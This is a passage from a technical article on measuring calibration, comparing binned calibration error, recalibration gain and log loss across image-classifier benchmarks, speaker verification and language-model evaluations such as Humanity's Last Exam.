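| Held-out gain, temperature scaling | 0.71 | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Held-out gain, beta calibration (three parameters) | 0.84 | 24% | 0.48 | 16% |
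| Held-out gain, V-ECE default | 0.84 | 27% | 0.48 | 16% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different figures, perhaps from another run, but the pattern is the same. There, most estimators fitted on the evaluation labels overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the draws, while the held-out estimators did so in 13% to 34%. The held-out estimates are lower bounds only on average, so some will be too high.

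The usual binned error did so poorly on these classifiers because their median absolute calibration error was only 0.012, which is less than the binned error expected from noise alone. With 15 bins and 2,000 predictions near 0.9, the noise formula from earlier gives an expected binned error of 0.021 for a perfectly calibrated model.

The methods differ less when we measure the size of the mistakes and ignore their direction. For the absolute error, the V-ECE default's mistakes added up to 22% of the total true error, compared with 28% for equal-mass bins and 34% for equal-width bins. Beta calibration also reached 22%, and it took about 3 milliseconds per 1,000 cases, while the V-ECE default took 1.6 seconds. For the squared error, the V-ECE default and the debiased binned error both came to 25%. Berta and colleagues call V-ECE significantly more accurate in the main text but report no significant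 difference in the appendix, so the two are best treated as tied. With more than two classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate of the five estimators they tested, though three of the other four were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions.

Binned error did better at ranking models. Berta and colleagues ordered the eight models of each dataset by estimated calibration error and compared that order with the true one. For absolute error with yes-or-no labels, the appendix gives an average rank correlation of 0.79 for equal-width bins and 0.66 for the V-ECE default. Equal-width bins also identified the best-calibrated model in 59% of the draws, against 32% for V-ECE. Noise inflates the binned errors of all eight models on the same test set, and a shared inflation doesn't change their order. With more than two classes, where the comparison didn't include the usual binned estimators,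 V-ECE ranked the models best.

### Why squared errors are harder to recover

V-ECE is weakest at estimating the squared error. According to the main text, the default version recovered a median of 0.84 of the absolute error for yes-or-no labels, but only 0.37 of the squared error, and 0.30 of the squared error with more than two classes. The appendix instead gives 0.48 and 0.34 for the squared errors, still far below the figure for the absolute error.

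The reason is that an imperfect recalibration function affects each estimate differently. Any inaccuracy in the function lowers the expected gain in the Brier score, as it does with log loss. For the Brier score, the reduction is the average squared distance between the recalibrated prediction and the calibration map. The estimate of absolute error is made worse only when the function moves a prediction in the wrong direction.

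Suppose a model is off by 0.02 everywhere, and the recalibrated predictions differ from the calibration map by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.016. The expected gain in the Brier score is $0.02^2 - 0.016^2$, which is 36% of the true squared error. Recalibration moves a prediction in the wrong direction only when the recalibrated prediction is off by more than 0.02 in the same direction as the model, which happens in about 11% of cases. These cases are counted as negative, so the estimate of the absolute error recovers $1 - 2 \times 0.11$, or about 79%, of the true value. The errors in this example are made up, but the resulting percentages are close to the benchmark's medians, which suggests that the recalibration functions were typically off by almost as much as the models they were correcting.

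The gain is negative if the recalibration errors exceed the model's own. With the default version, this happened in 189 of 528 draws for the squared error and in 83 for the absolute error, and Berta and colleagues replaced those estimates with 0. With bins as the recalibration function, more than half of the squared-error estimates were 0, so the table shows a median of 0.00.

The shortfall shrinks as the true error grows, because a large error is easy to distinguish from noise. Many of the binary classifiers in the benchmark were nearly calibrated, so its results mostly describe the cases where this is hardest.

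### Distance to a map fitted on the test data

An analyst who wants the size of the error rather than a lower bound could fit a recalibration function $g$ on the test data and average how far it moves the predictions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|g(s_i)-s_i\big|$$

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, propose this for any recalibration method and prove that binned error is a special case. Within each bin, the function behind binned error is a line of slope 1 with a fitted height, so it moves all the predictions in the bin by the same amount. For the 0.65/0.75 forecasts with five bins, this function leaves both groups where they are, which matches their binned error of 0. A function that was flat within each bin would move both groups to 0.70, an average distance of 0.05.

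If binning is treated as fitting a function, the number of bins is a setting of that function, and the analyst can choose it by cross-validation with a proper scoring rule. Likelihood or the Brier score would then be used directly in computing binned error.

Kängsepp and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million artificial images that resemble the photographs in CIFAR-10. With so many images, they could estimate the true calibration map very precisely by fitting an order-preserving function to one million held-out cases. They ran the estimators on test sets of 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 cases, using predictions from three networks recalibrated by six methods.

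Choosing the number of bins by cross-validation reduced the estimated map's average distance from the true map to 0.0085, compared with 0.0095 for 15 equal-mass bins. A continuous piecewise linear function reduced it further, to 0.0063. But a better map didn't always give a better estimate of the calibration error. Fifteen bins with a correction for noise were among the best methods for estimating the error, while cross-validated bins ranked near the bottom of the ten methods in the one-vs-rest tasks.

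Errors in an estimated calibration map can cancel when we average the map's distance from the predictions to get the calibration error. In one of the paper's illustrations, which used 3,000 artificial cases, a piecewise linear map was off by 0.020 on average and a map with 14 bins was off by 0.040. But the binned map gave the more accurate estimate of calibration error, off by 0.0024 rather than 0.0045. A proper scoring rule favours the more accurate map, so it can favour a method that is worse at estimating calibration error.

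Noise in the fitted map tends to add distance, which explains many of the overestimates in the table above. The kernel method shows this effect. When Berta and colleagues took the average distance to its fitted map, the median estimate was 2.20 times the true absolute error, but it fell to 0.67 times when they used the same map only to decide the direction of each move.

The kernel method in that benchmark comes from *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*. Popordanoska and colleagues later extended the approach to the KL calibration error. For each case $i$, a kernel estimator of this type takes a weighted average of the other cases' labels, with the most weight on similar predictions:

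$$\hat c(s_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}K(s_i,s_j)\,y_j}{\sum_{j\ne i}K(s_i,s_j)}$$

It then averages the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat c(s_i)\,\|\,s_i)$ over all cases. Noise also biases this estimate upwards. If each weighted average is about as precise as the mean of $m$ labels, its variance for a calibrated model is $s(1-s)/m$. Dividing by $2s(1-s)$, as in the approximation for small gaps, gives an expected estimate of about $1/(2m)$ nats when the true error is zero. With $m = 100$, this is 0.005 nats. A wider kernel reduces this bias but lets more gaps of opposite sign cancel.

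### What the tests imply for log loss

Nearly all of these experiments test changes in a score after recalibration, or distances from an estimated map. Only one compares the raw log loss of different models whose calibration is known. Ferrer and Ramos generated 100,000 cases with two classes and made one set of predictions underconfident and another overconfident. They also built a perfectly calibrated classifier for a harder version of the task, in which the classes overlapped more. All three had the same log loss relative to the entropy of the base rate, and the overconfident predictions had a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated ones, so an analyst could not have identified the calibrated classifier from either score.

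The V-ECE benchmark tests absolute and squared gaps and the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, but not the KL calibration error. For small gaps, however, the KL divergence is approximately the squared gap divided by $2c(1-c)$. In the example with a gap of 0.02 and recalibration errors of 0.016, a log-loss gain would therefore also recover only about 36% of the true error. Gains in log loss, like gains in the Brier score, probably miss much of the miscalibration of nearly calibrated models. They could miss even more when predictions are near 0 and 1, because a single confident mistake by the recalibration function can add so much to the log loss.

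A held-out gain in log loss several standard errors above zero is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a gain near zero is much weaker evidence of calibration, especially if the analyst tried only temperature scaling.

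## Experiments on trained classifiers

The true calibration error of a real model is unknown, so experiments can show only whether log loss and binned error lead to the same conclusion and, when they don't, which known difference between them is the likely cause.

### Temperature scaling in 2017

The experiments that made binned error popular also allow a good comparison with log loss. Guo and colleagues trained image and document classifiers using 19 combinations of network and dataset. They fitted several recalibration methods on validation data and computed both measures on separate test data.

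Temperature scaling, fitted by minimizing log loss, lowered the test log loss in all 19 cases and the binned error in 18. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the log loss fell from 1.498 to 1.044 and the binned error from 16.5% to 1.3%. The exception was a classifier of Reuters news articles, whose binned error rose from 0.85% to 0.91%. With 2,189 test documents, the accuracy alone has a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, so a rise of 0.06 points is well within sampling noise.

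The two measures agreed much less about histogram binning, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency in its bin. With many classes, Guo and colleagues did this for each class separately and rescaled the results to add up to one. Histogram binning lowered the binned error in 17 of the 19 cases but raised the log loss in 13.

| Network and dataset | Recalibration | Binned error | Log loss | Wrong top class |
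|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 110, CIFAR-100 | None | 16.53% | 1.498 | 27.8% |
| | Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 1.044 | 27.8% |
| | Histogram binning | 2.66% | 1.438 | 34.8% |
| ResNet 50, Stanford Cars | None | 4.30% | 0.549 | 14.3% |
| | Temperature scaling | 2.35% | 0.531 | 14.3% |
| | Histogram binning | 1.74% | 0.798 | 16.2% |
| DenseNet 161, ImageNet | None | 6.28% | 0.934 | 22.6% |
| | Temperature scaling | 1.99% | 0.889 | 22.6% |
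| | Histogram binning | 4.52% | 1.472 | 48.3% |

On ImageNet, histogram binning more than doubled the share of wrong answers. The binned error still fell, because the new confidences matched the new, much lower accuracy better than the old ones had matched the old accuracy. On the car photographs, an analyst who went by binned error would have chosen histogram binning over temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues conclude that log loss "roughly follows the trends" of binned error. That is fair for large improvements, but not for methods that perform similarly. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, performed almost the same as temperature scaling. The method with the lower log loss also had the lower binned error in nine cases and the higher binned error in nine, and the two methods tied on both measures in the remaining case. Knowing which method did better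 on one measure therefore didn't help predict which did better on the other.

### Replacing every confidence with the average

Histogram binning improved the binned error by accident while making the predictions worse. One can do the same on purpose with mean replacement, the trick described earlier that gives every top prediction the model's average accuracy as its confidence. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* introduces this trick and tests it on a widely used vision transformer, with 10,000 ImageNet images for fitting and 40,000 for testing.

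| Recalibration | Accuracy | Binned error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Best order-preserving function | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest binned error, and also the lowest equal-mass and kernel-smoothed errors. However, its confidences carry no information about which images the model is likely to get wrong, and the log loss more than doubles.

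The size of that jump is partly an artefact of the paper's choice to divide the remaining 14.9% of the probability equally among the other 999 classes. The loss is 0.16 nats when the top class is right and 8.8 nats when it is wrong, which averages to the 1.447 in the table. About 1.03 nats of this average come from the equal division. A version that kept the relative probabilities of the other classes would raise the log loss much less and be harder to catch.

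Histogram binning and the order-preserving function have infinite log loss because they gave some correct classes a probability of zero. We can therefore use the Brier score, but not the log loss, to tell which of the two methods did more damage.

### Fitting the temperature to binned error

If low binned error is the goal, why fit the temperature by log loss at all? In 2021, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, tried fitting it to binned error instead. The ordinary binned error is hard to minimise with the usual gradient methods, because a small change in a prediction normally leaves it in the same bin, and the bin edges cause jumps. In their soft version, every prediction belongs partly to every bin. A prediction with confidence $s$ belongs to the bin with centre $\xi_j$ with weight

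$$u_j(s) = \frac{e^{-(s-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-(s-\xi_k)^2/\tau}}$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, the soft bins turn into ordinary ones.

Temperatures fitted to the soft binned error gave lower binned errors than temperatures fitted by log loss, across the datasets and training methods in the study. In most cases this was also true on deliberately corrupted images, which the networks had not seen in training. The result on ordinary test images was expected, since fitting to the soft binned error minimises almost the same quantity that the test measured. But it shows that the temperature with the best likelihood does not give the lowest binned error.

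The more surprising result is that a temperature fitted by log loss can make the binned error worse than no recalibration at all. Karandikar and colleagues report this for some networks trained with focal loss, which multiplies each case's log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. (Their binned error uses equal-mass bins and root-mean-square gaps.)

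| Dataset | Training loss | Binned error | After temperature scaling by log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 9.10% | 5.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 4.66% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss plus soft binned error | 2.30% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 5.59% | 1.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss | 5.45% | 2.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss plus soft binned error | 1.19% | 2.08% |
| ImageNet | Log loss | 3.81% | 2.17% |

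The paper's main text gives such figures for 14 selected training setups. Temperature scaling raised the binned error in four of the six setups that used focal loss and in none of the other eight.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a yes-or-no model predicts 0.95 for half of the cases, where the event happens 99% of the time, and 0.70 for the other half, where it happens 69% of the time. The model is underconfident about the first group and almost exactly right about the second. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 0.80, which moves the predictions to 0.975 and 0.742. The log loss falls from 0.350 to 0.344, but the absolute calibration error rises from 0.025 to 0.034. Correcting the first group lowers the log loss considerably because its predictions are near 1, but a single temperature can't do that without making the second group overconfident. Networks trained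 with focal loss on CIFAR-100 tend to be underconfident, so a similar effect may explain the table. Another possible cause is that, with 100 classes, the log loss depends on the whole list of probabilities, while the binned error depends only on the top one.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, also found that log loss can fall while binned error rises, this time with a more flexible method. (This is a different Guo from the one who led the 2017 study.) Their method gives each image its own temperature, based on the gap between its two largest logits. They fitted it by log loss to a vision transformer's ImageNet predictions. The test log loss fell throughout all 80 passes through the fitting data, but the binned error began to rise after pass 30. Between passes 30 and 80, the log loss fell by 15%, while the binned error rose by 8%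 relative to its value at pass 30.

In this case, improving the likelihood makes the binned error worse, which the paper presents as worse calibration. But the method is a form of post-processing, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two predicted probabilities. By the one-way rule, if the test log loss falls below that of the original predictions, the KL calibration error of the full list of 1,000 probabilities has fallen by at least as much. The average gap for the top class got worse after pass 30. Whether that matters more than the other 999 probabilities depends on what the user does with the predictions.

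### Recalibration methods at a larger scale

Nineteen networks is a small sample, and researchers have published dozens of recalibration methods since 2017. *CalArena* compares them on 1,791 pairs of model and dataset, covering tabular data and images. For each pair, it fits every applicable method on held-out predictions and records how much the test score improves. Its main measure is improvement in Brier score, because log loss can be infinite, but it also reports log loss and the binned error with 15 bins.

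The largest group has 832 pairs, from eight kinds of model on 104 yes-or-no tabular datasets. The table shows average improvements for a few of the methods. A negative number means the method made things worse. The rank is out of 20 methods, one of which is leaving the predictions unchanged.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss | Binned error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 (1st) | 0.013 (6th) | 0.92 (13th) |
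| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 (11th) | 0.013 (7th) | 0.67 (18th) |
| Best order-preserving function | 0.0023 (12th) | −0.162 (20th) | 1.81 (5th) |
| Observed frequency in ten equal-mass bins | −0.0044 (20th) | −0.125 (18th) | 2.44 (1st) |

Quadratic scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the logit and its square, improved the Brier score most, and recalibration with equal-mass bins worsened it most. But recalibration with equal-mass bins ranks first on binned error, while quadratic scaling ranks thirteenth. Over all 20 methods, the rank correlation between average improvement in log loss and in binned error is about −0.36, so methods that did well on one tended to do somewhat badly on the other. The confidence intervals are wide, and many neighbouring ranks could easily swap.

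For image classifiers with several classes, the same calculation gives a correlation of about +0.79. These networks were initially badly miscalibrated, and the best method lowered their binned error by 8.9 percentage points and their log loss by 0.58. On the tabular data, there was much less to correct. Even the best methods beat another randomly chosen method only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for the unchanged predictions. So log loss and binned error tend to agree when a recalibration method removes a large amount of miscalibration. When there is little to remove, the ranking depends more on noise in the binned error and on how much refinement each method destroys.

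Noise probably also explains part of the success of recalibrating with bins. A model recalibrated with ten bins returns at most ten different values, so its predictions occupy at most ten of the fifteen test bins. If noise grows with the square root of the number of occupied bins, as in the earlier formula, this alone cuts the noise by nearly a fifth, without any improvement in calibration. *CalArena* therefore uses binned error as a diagnostic, not to rank methods.

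In the most extreme case, which used eight ImageNet models, recalibrating each of the 1,000 classes with equal-mass bins lowered the average binned error by 2.8 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points and raised log loss by 3.1 nats. Ranked by binned error alone, this method came fifth out of ten, ahead of leaving the predictions unchanged.

On the 832 tabular pairs, the best order-preserving function improved the Brier score but raised log loss by 0.162 nats, probably because a few predictions at or very near 0 or 1 were wrong. A smoothed version of the same function came fifth on the Brier score and nineteenth on log loss. A handful of cases can therefore raise log loss after recalibration, and checking the largest individual losses before rejecting a method can show whether this has happened.

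### Comparing different networks

So far, each comparison has involved one model before and after recalibration. Log loss is far less informative about calibration when the models differ, as the 2017 results for five networks on CIFAR-100 show. The fourth and fifth columns below come from temperature scaling, and the binned errors are for the original predictions.

| Network | Wrong top class | Log loss | Log loss after scaling | Fall in log loss | Binned error |
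|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 110 with stochastic depth | 24.9% | 1.116 | 0.861 | 0.254 | 12.7% |
| DenseNet 40 | 26.5% | 1.013 | 0.903 | 0.111 | 10.4% |
| ResNet 110 | 27.8% | 1.498 | 1.044 | 0.454 | 16.5% |
| Wide ResNet 32 | 28.0% | 1.343 | 1.057 | 0.287 | 15.0% |
| LeNet 5 | 44.9% | 1.664 | 1.656 | 0.008 | 4.9% |

LeNet, a small network with a much older design, has the highest log loss and the lowest binned calibration error. Its log loss is high because it misclassifies 45% of the images, and recalibrating it with temperature scaling would remove almost none of that loss.

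After temperature scaling, ranking the five networks by log loss gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Ranking them by the reduction in log loss from scaling gives the same order as binned error. The original log loss matches neither order because it is the sum of the scaled log loss and the reduction. On CIFAR-10, log loss after scaling again gives the same order as accuracy. The reduction in log loss and the binned error give different orders for three networks there, but the binned errors of those three are within half a percentage point of one another.

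Accuracy and calibration often diverge because the same design choices affect them differently. Guo and colleagues found that making a network deeper or wider could improve its accuracy while increasing its binned calibration error. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept lowering this error well past the point where accuracy was best.

Researchers who compare networks sometimes report the log-likelihood after temperature scaling, known as the calibrated log-likelihood, because differences in the scale of the logits can otherwise change the ranking. In the table, DenseNet has a better log-likelihood than the ResNet with stochastic depth only because its logits are better scaled, and dividing each network's logits by a suitable temperature reverses the order. If a study recalibrates only its own method, that method can appear better when it is not. If there is no validation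 set, the analyst can split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half, score the other, swap the halves and average the results. Repeating this with several random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split.

The calibrated log-likelihood is a fairer way to compare networks, but it doesn't measure calibration. Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration error before the score is computed. The score then reflects the refinement loss and any miscalibration that a single temperature can't correct, so a network that was badly overconfident before scaling can have an excellent calibrated log-likelihood. To assess calibration, an analyst also needs the original log-likelihood. The difference between the two is the recalibration gain.

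Recalibration can also reverse the ranking of two prompts for the same model. Ferrer and Ramos used the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with either no examples in the prompt or four. The normalised log loss (log loss divided by the entropy of the base rate) was 0.917 without examples and 1.073 with four. After recalibration with a scale and an offset for the logits, it was 0.495 without examples and 0.404 with four. The four examples had made GPT-2 much better at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its log loss was higher until they were recalibrated.

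A better-calibrated network can still be the worse choice. On CIFAR-10, Ferrer and Ramos compared a recalibrated ResNet-20 with an unrecalibrated RepVGG. The ResNet's top-class binned error was 0.8% and the RepVGG's was 3.2%, but the RepVGG had the lower normalised log loss (0.092 against 0.101) and lower costs on all three decision problems in the study. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that nobody should choose between systems by their calibration. I think that is right for anyone who only wants the better probabilities. Recalibrating the chosen network also takes little effort, and it lowered the RepVGG's log loss to 0.074.

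### Speaker verification and the size of the error

Recalibration gain dates to 2006, when Brümmer and du Preez proposed a version of it for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. Forensic scientists later adopted the measure, but it was little used outside these two fields. Ferrer and Ramos generalised it to any recalibration function and any number of classes.

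The experiments applied the method to speech, image and text classifiers, adjusting the logits with a scale and offsets fitted by cross-validation. SITW and FVCAUS in the table are speaker-verification datasets. The binned error is computed from the probability of the top class for the CIFAR networks and of one fixed class for the others.

| Dataset and system | Normalised log loss | After recalibration | Share removed | Binned error |
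|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITW | 0.189 | 0.158 | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| FVCAUS | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 with four examples | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.153 | 0.103 | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 0.266 | 0.243 | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 5.6% |

The FVCAUS system separated same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs almost perfectly, but its probabilities were so far off that a constant forecast would have had about half its log loss. Its binned error of 8.6% barely reflects this. In the 2017 experiments, a network that classified birds had a slightly larger binned error, 9.2%, but temperature scaling cut its log loss by only 10%.

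On SITW, recalibration removed a sixth of the log loss, although the binned error was only 0.2%. Speaker-verification data usually contain far more pairs with different speakers than with the same one. When nearly all the correct probabilities are close to zero, the average gap in percentage points can't be large unless the system is extremely wrong. For example, if one pair in 200 has the same speaker, a system that gives every pair a probability of zero has a binned error of only 0.5% but an infinite log loss.

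Ferrer and Ramos present these results as failures of binned error, and they are if the purpose is to find out whether recalibration is worth doing. But the two columns have different units, since one is a share of the system's log loss and the other is an average gap. The 0.2% is a reasonable estimate of how far a typical probability on SITW is from the observed frequency.

The RepVGG network on CIFAR-100 shows the opposite pattern, with a binned error of 5.6% and almost no gain from recalibration. Ferrer and Ramos suggest that binned error may overstate the miscalibration because it ignores the other 99 classes, or that a scale and offsets may not be the right correction. The second explanation must be at least partly right, because the binned error was still 5.0% after recalibration, and noise would account for only about one percentage point of that on the standard test set of 10,000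 images.

The two figures are still compatible. The classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common, so a normalised log loss of 0.200 is 0.92 nats, and 0.8% of that is 0.007 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, an average gap of 0.056 implies a KL calibration error of at least 0.006 nats. A network's confidences can thus be off by more than five percentage points on average with very little loss of likelihood, especially on a hard task where most of the loss comes from refinement.

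### Calibration during training

Developers also watch log loss while a network trains, so its curve could serve as a record of calibration. Guo and colleagues tracked the ResNet with stochastic depth during training on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then rose again over the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

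Their explanation is that the network had learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly. After that, it could lower the training loss mainly by becoming more confident, and it became more confident about test images too, including those it got wrong. The fitted temperature supports this because it kept rising during training, so the logits needed more and more shrinking.

The rising log loss in this stretch of training reflected worse calibration. The falling error rate makes this plausible, since a network that was also getting worse at separating the classes would probably have made more mistakes.

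Developers usually keep the version of a network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, the 2025 paper that related calibration error to recalibration gain, found that the two parts of this loss, calibration error and refinement loss, reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total may be best for neither. Because post-processing can easily correct miscalibration but can't restore a lost ability to tell the classes apart, the paper recommends choosing the epoch by the validation loss after temperature scaling, which mainly reflects refinement, and then recalibrating the chosen network.

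Over a training run, log loss can improve while calibration gets much worse. A network that gives each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, because the classes are equally common. Its log loss is 4.61. By the end of training, the ResNet with stochastic depth had a log loss of 1.12 and a binned error of 12.7%.

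## Practice in language-model evaluation and forecasting

An image classifier returns a probability for each class, but a language model mainly outputs text, so evaluators first have to decide what counts as its probability. That decision determines what the log-likelihood measures.

### Three probabilities for one answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train the model by minimising log loss on these probabilities. The log-likelihood of a text is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens. It measures how well the model predicts wording, and a model that gives an answer a high probability may still split that probability among several ways of writing it.

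For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually take only the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to one. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, first add up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "A." and "a". The log-likelihood is then the average logarithm of the probability of the correct option.

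The model can also state its confidence in text, such as "90%". If the number refers to the model's own answer, the label is whether that answer was right. In forecasting, the number usually refers to an event, and the label is whether the event happened.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.45 to the token "A", 0.15 to the same letter with a space in front, 0.20 to "B", 0.05 each to "C" and "D", and 0.10 to all other tokens. It answers A and says it is 90% sure. The same answer then has three different log losses:

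| Probability | Log loss if A is correct | Log loss if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| Answer option | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| Stated confidence | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Measured calibration also depends on how probabilities are obtained from the model. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested one Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778 for the model's stated confidence, 0.700 for the probability of the token "True" when the model was asked to check its answer, and 0.251 for the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

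### How current evaluations group predictions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of very hard expert questions, now numbering 2,500, on which models give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark lists root-mean-square calibration error beside accuracy. It uses the default settings of an existing implementation but doesn't state the bin size.

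That implementation uses equal-mass bins of a fixed size. *AugMix* (2019), an image-classification paper, uses the same kind of binning with 100 predictions per bin. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether language models stand by their own assertions, uses 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 theorem-proving problems, runs the code released with Humanity's Last Exam but sets the bin size to 40. Matta and colleagues describe the measure differently, citing Humanity's Last Exam for a version with 20 equal-width bins.

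For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions near 0.5, noise alone produces a root-mean-square error of about 0.08 with 40 answers per bin and 0.05 with 100.

Equal-width bins are still common elsewhere. Prophet Arena is a benchmark on which models forecast real events. Its ranking library, documented in AI Prophet's *src.pm_rank.model.calibration*, uses ten equal-width bins by default and offers equal-mass bins as an option. By default, it also weights each event by the number of prediction markets it contains, which can change the result as well. TorchMetrics, a widely used software library, defaults to 15 equal-width bins and absolute gaps, according to its *Calibration Error* documentation. *Calibration without Ground Truth* is unusual in also trying a number of bins that grows with the cube root of the sample size, as Futami and Fujisawa's theory recommends.

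Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which fall exactly on the edges of ten equal-width bins. Classifiers rarely have this problem. An example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the treatment of edge values can matter. One of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The binned error is 0.0098 if a forecast of exactly 10% belongs to the second bin, but 0.0003 if it belongs to the first, because all 100 forecasts then share one bin. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a paper on training models to estimate confidence, places such forecasts in the first bin.

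Paleka and colleagues use the example to show that binned error favours a constant forecast. A forecast of 1% for every cardinal has a binned error of zero, but its log loss is 0.056, compared with 0.032 for the better-informed forecaster.

Evaluators also have to decide how to handle answers with no stated confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* leaves them out of its confidence measures but counts them in its accuracy. UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a software version of the benchmark, has the judge model record a missing confidence as 100%. A wrong answer with no stated confidence then has infinite log loss, although the model never claimed to be certain.

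### Reading a published calibration error

In late November 2026, two models on the Scale Labs leaderboard had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The choice of bins is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The choice of bins matters little when a model errs in the same direction at every level of confidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a study of a model that returns probabilities for its decisions, found a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767. The model was underconfident in every occupied bin, so the usual binned error equalled the difference between these two figures, 0.214, whether the study used 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins or equal-mass bins. A table that gives mean confidence next to accuracy also shows the direction of the error, which the binned error does not.

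The leaderboard doesn't report Brier scores, but its figures also give a lower bound on them. Within any bin, the average squared difference between confidence and label is at least the square of the average difference, so the Brier score is at least the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. For the model with an error of 51%, that is at least 0.26. Stating 46.44% for every answer would have given the model a Brier score of 0.249, so its actual confidences were worse than a constant. Allowing for rounding, the same is true of at least 44 of the 53 models with a listed calibration error.

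For the model with an error of 20%, the bound is only 0.04, which is too low to show whether the model is good at recognising its mistakes or gives nearly the same confidence every time. A log loss or Brier score for the stated confidences would help to distinguish these cases.

### Why a base model should be calibrated in one coarse sense

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's binned calibration error on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The error was 0.007 for the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and 0.074 after further training.

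Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for the first figure. They divide plausible texts into a set of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ in the training distribution and $\hat p(x)$ its probability under the model. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Their measure of miscalibration is

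$$\delta = \big|\hat p(A) - p(A)\big|$$

If $\delta$ is zero, texts that the model generates fall in $A$ exactly as often as texts from the training distribution do.

To see why training should make $\delta$ small, multiply the model's probabilities inside $A$ by a number $s$, then rescale everything to add up to one. The expected log loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

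The derivative at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If it isn't zero, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so the model was not at a minimum. The best $s$ lowers the loss by the KL divergence from $p(A)$ to $\hat p(A)$, which is at least $2\delta^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. If no such rescaling lowers the loss by more than 0.02 nats per text, $\delta$ is at most 0.10. The argument requires that the model can represent this rescaling, just as the earlier results on the post-processing gap require that a network can adjust its own output.

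This is a very weak form of calibration. It tests only one threshold, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model giving every text the same probability also has a $\delta$ of zero. It also concerns the probability of whole texts, not whether an answer is right. The argument makes GPT-4's low binned error on MMLU less surprising but doesn't predict it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model with a small $\delta$ will sometimes generate false statements when valid and false statements are hard to tell apart.

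### What later training changes

Later training often rewards something other than likelihood. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the base model gives them those probabilities. Its log loss is 0.673. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this model's average reward is 0.52. A model that always answers A has a higher average reward, 0.60, but an infinite log loss.

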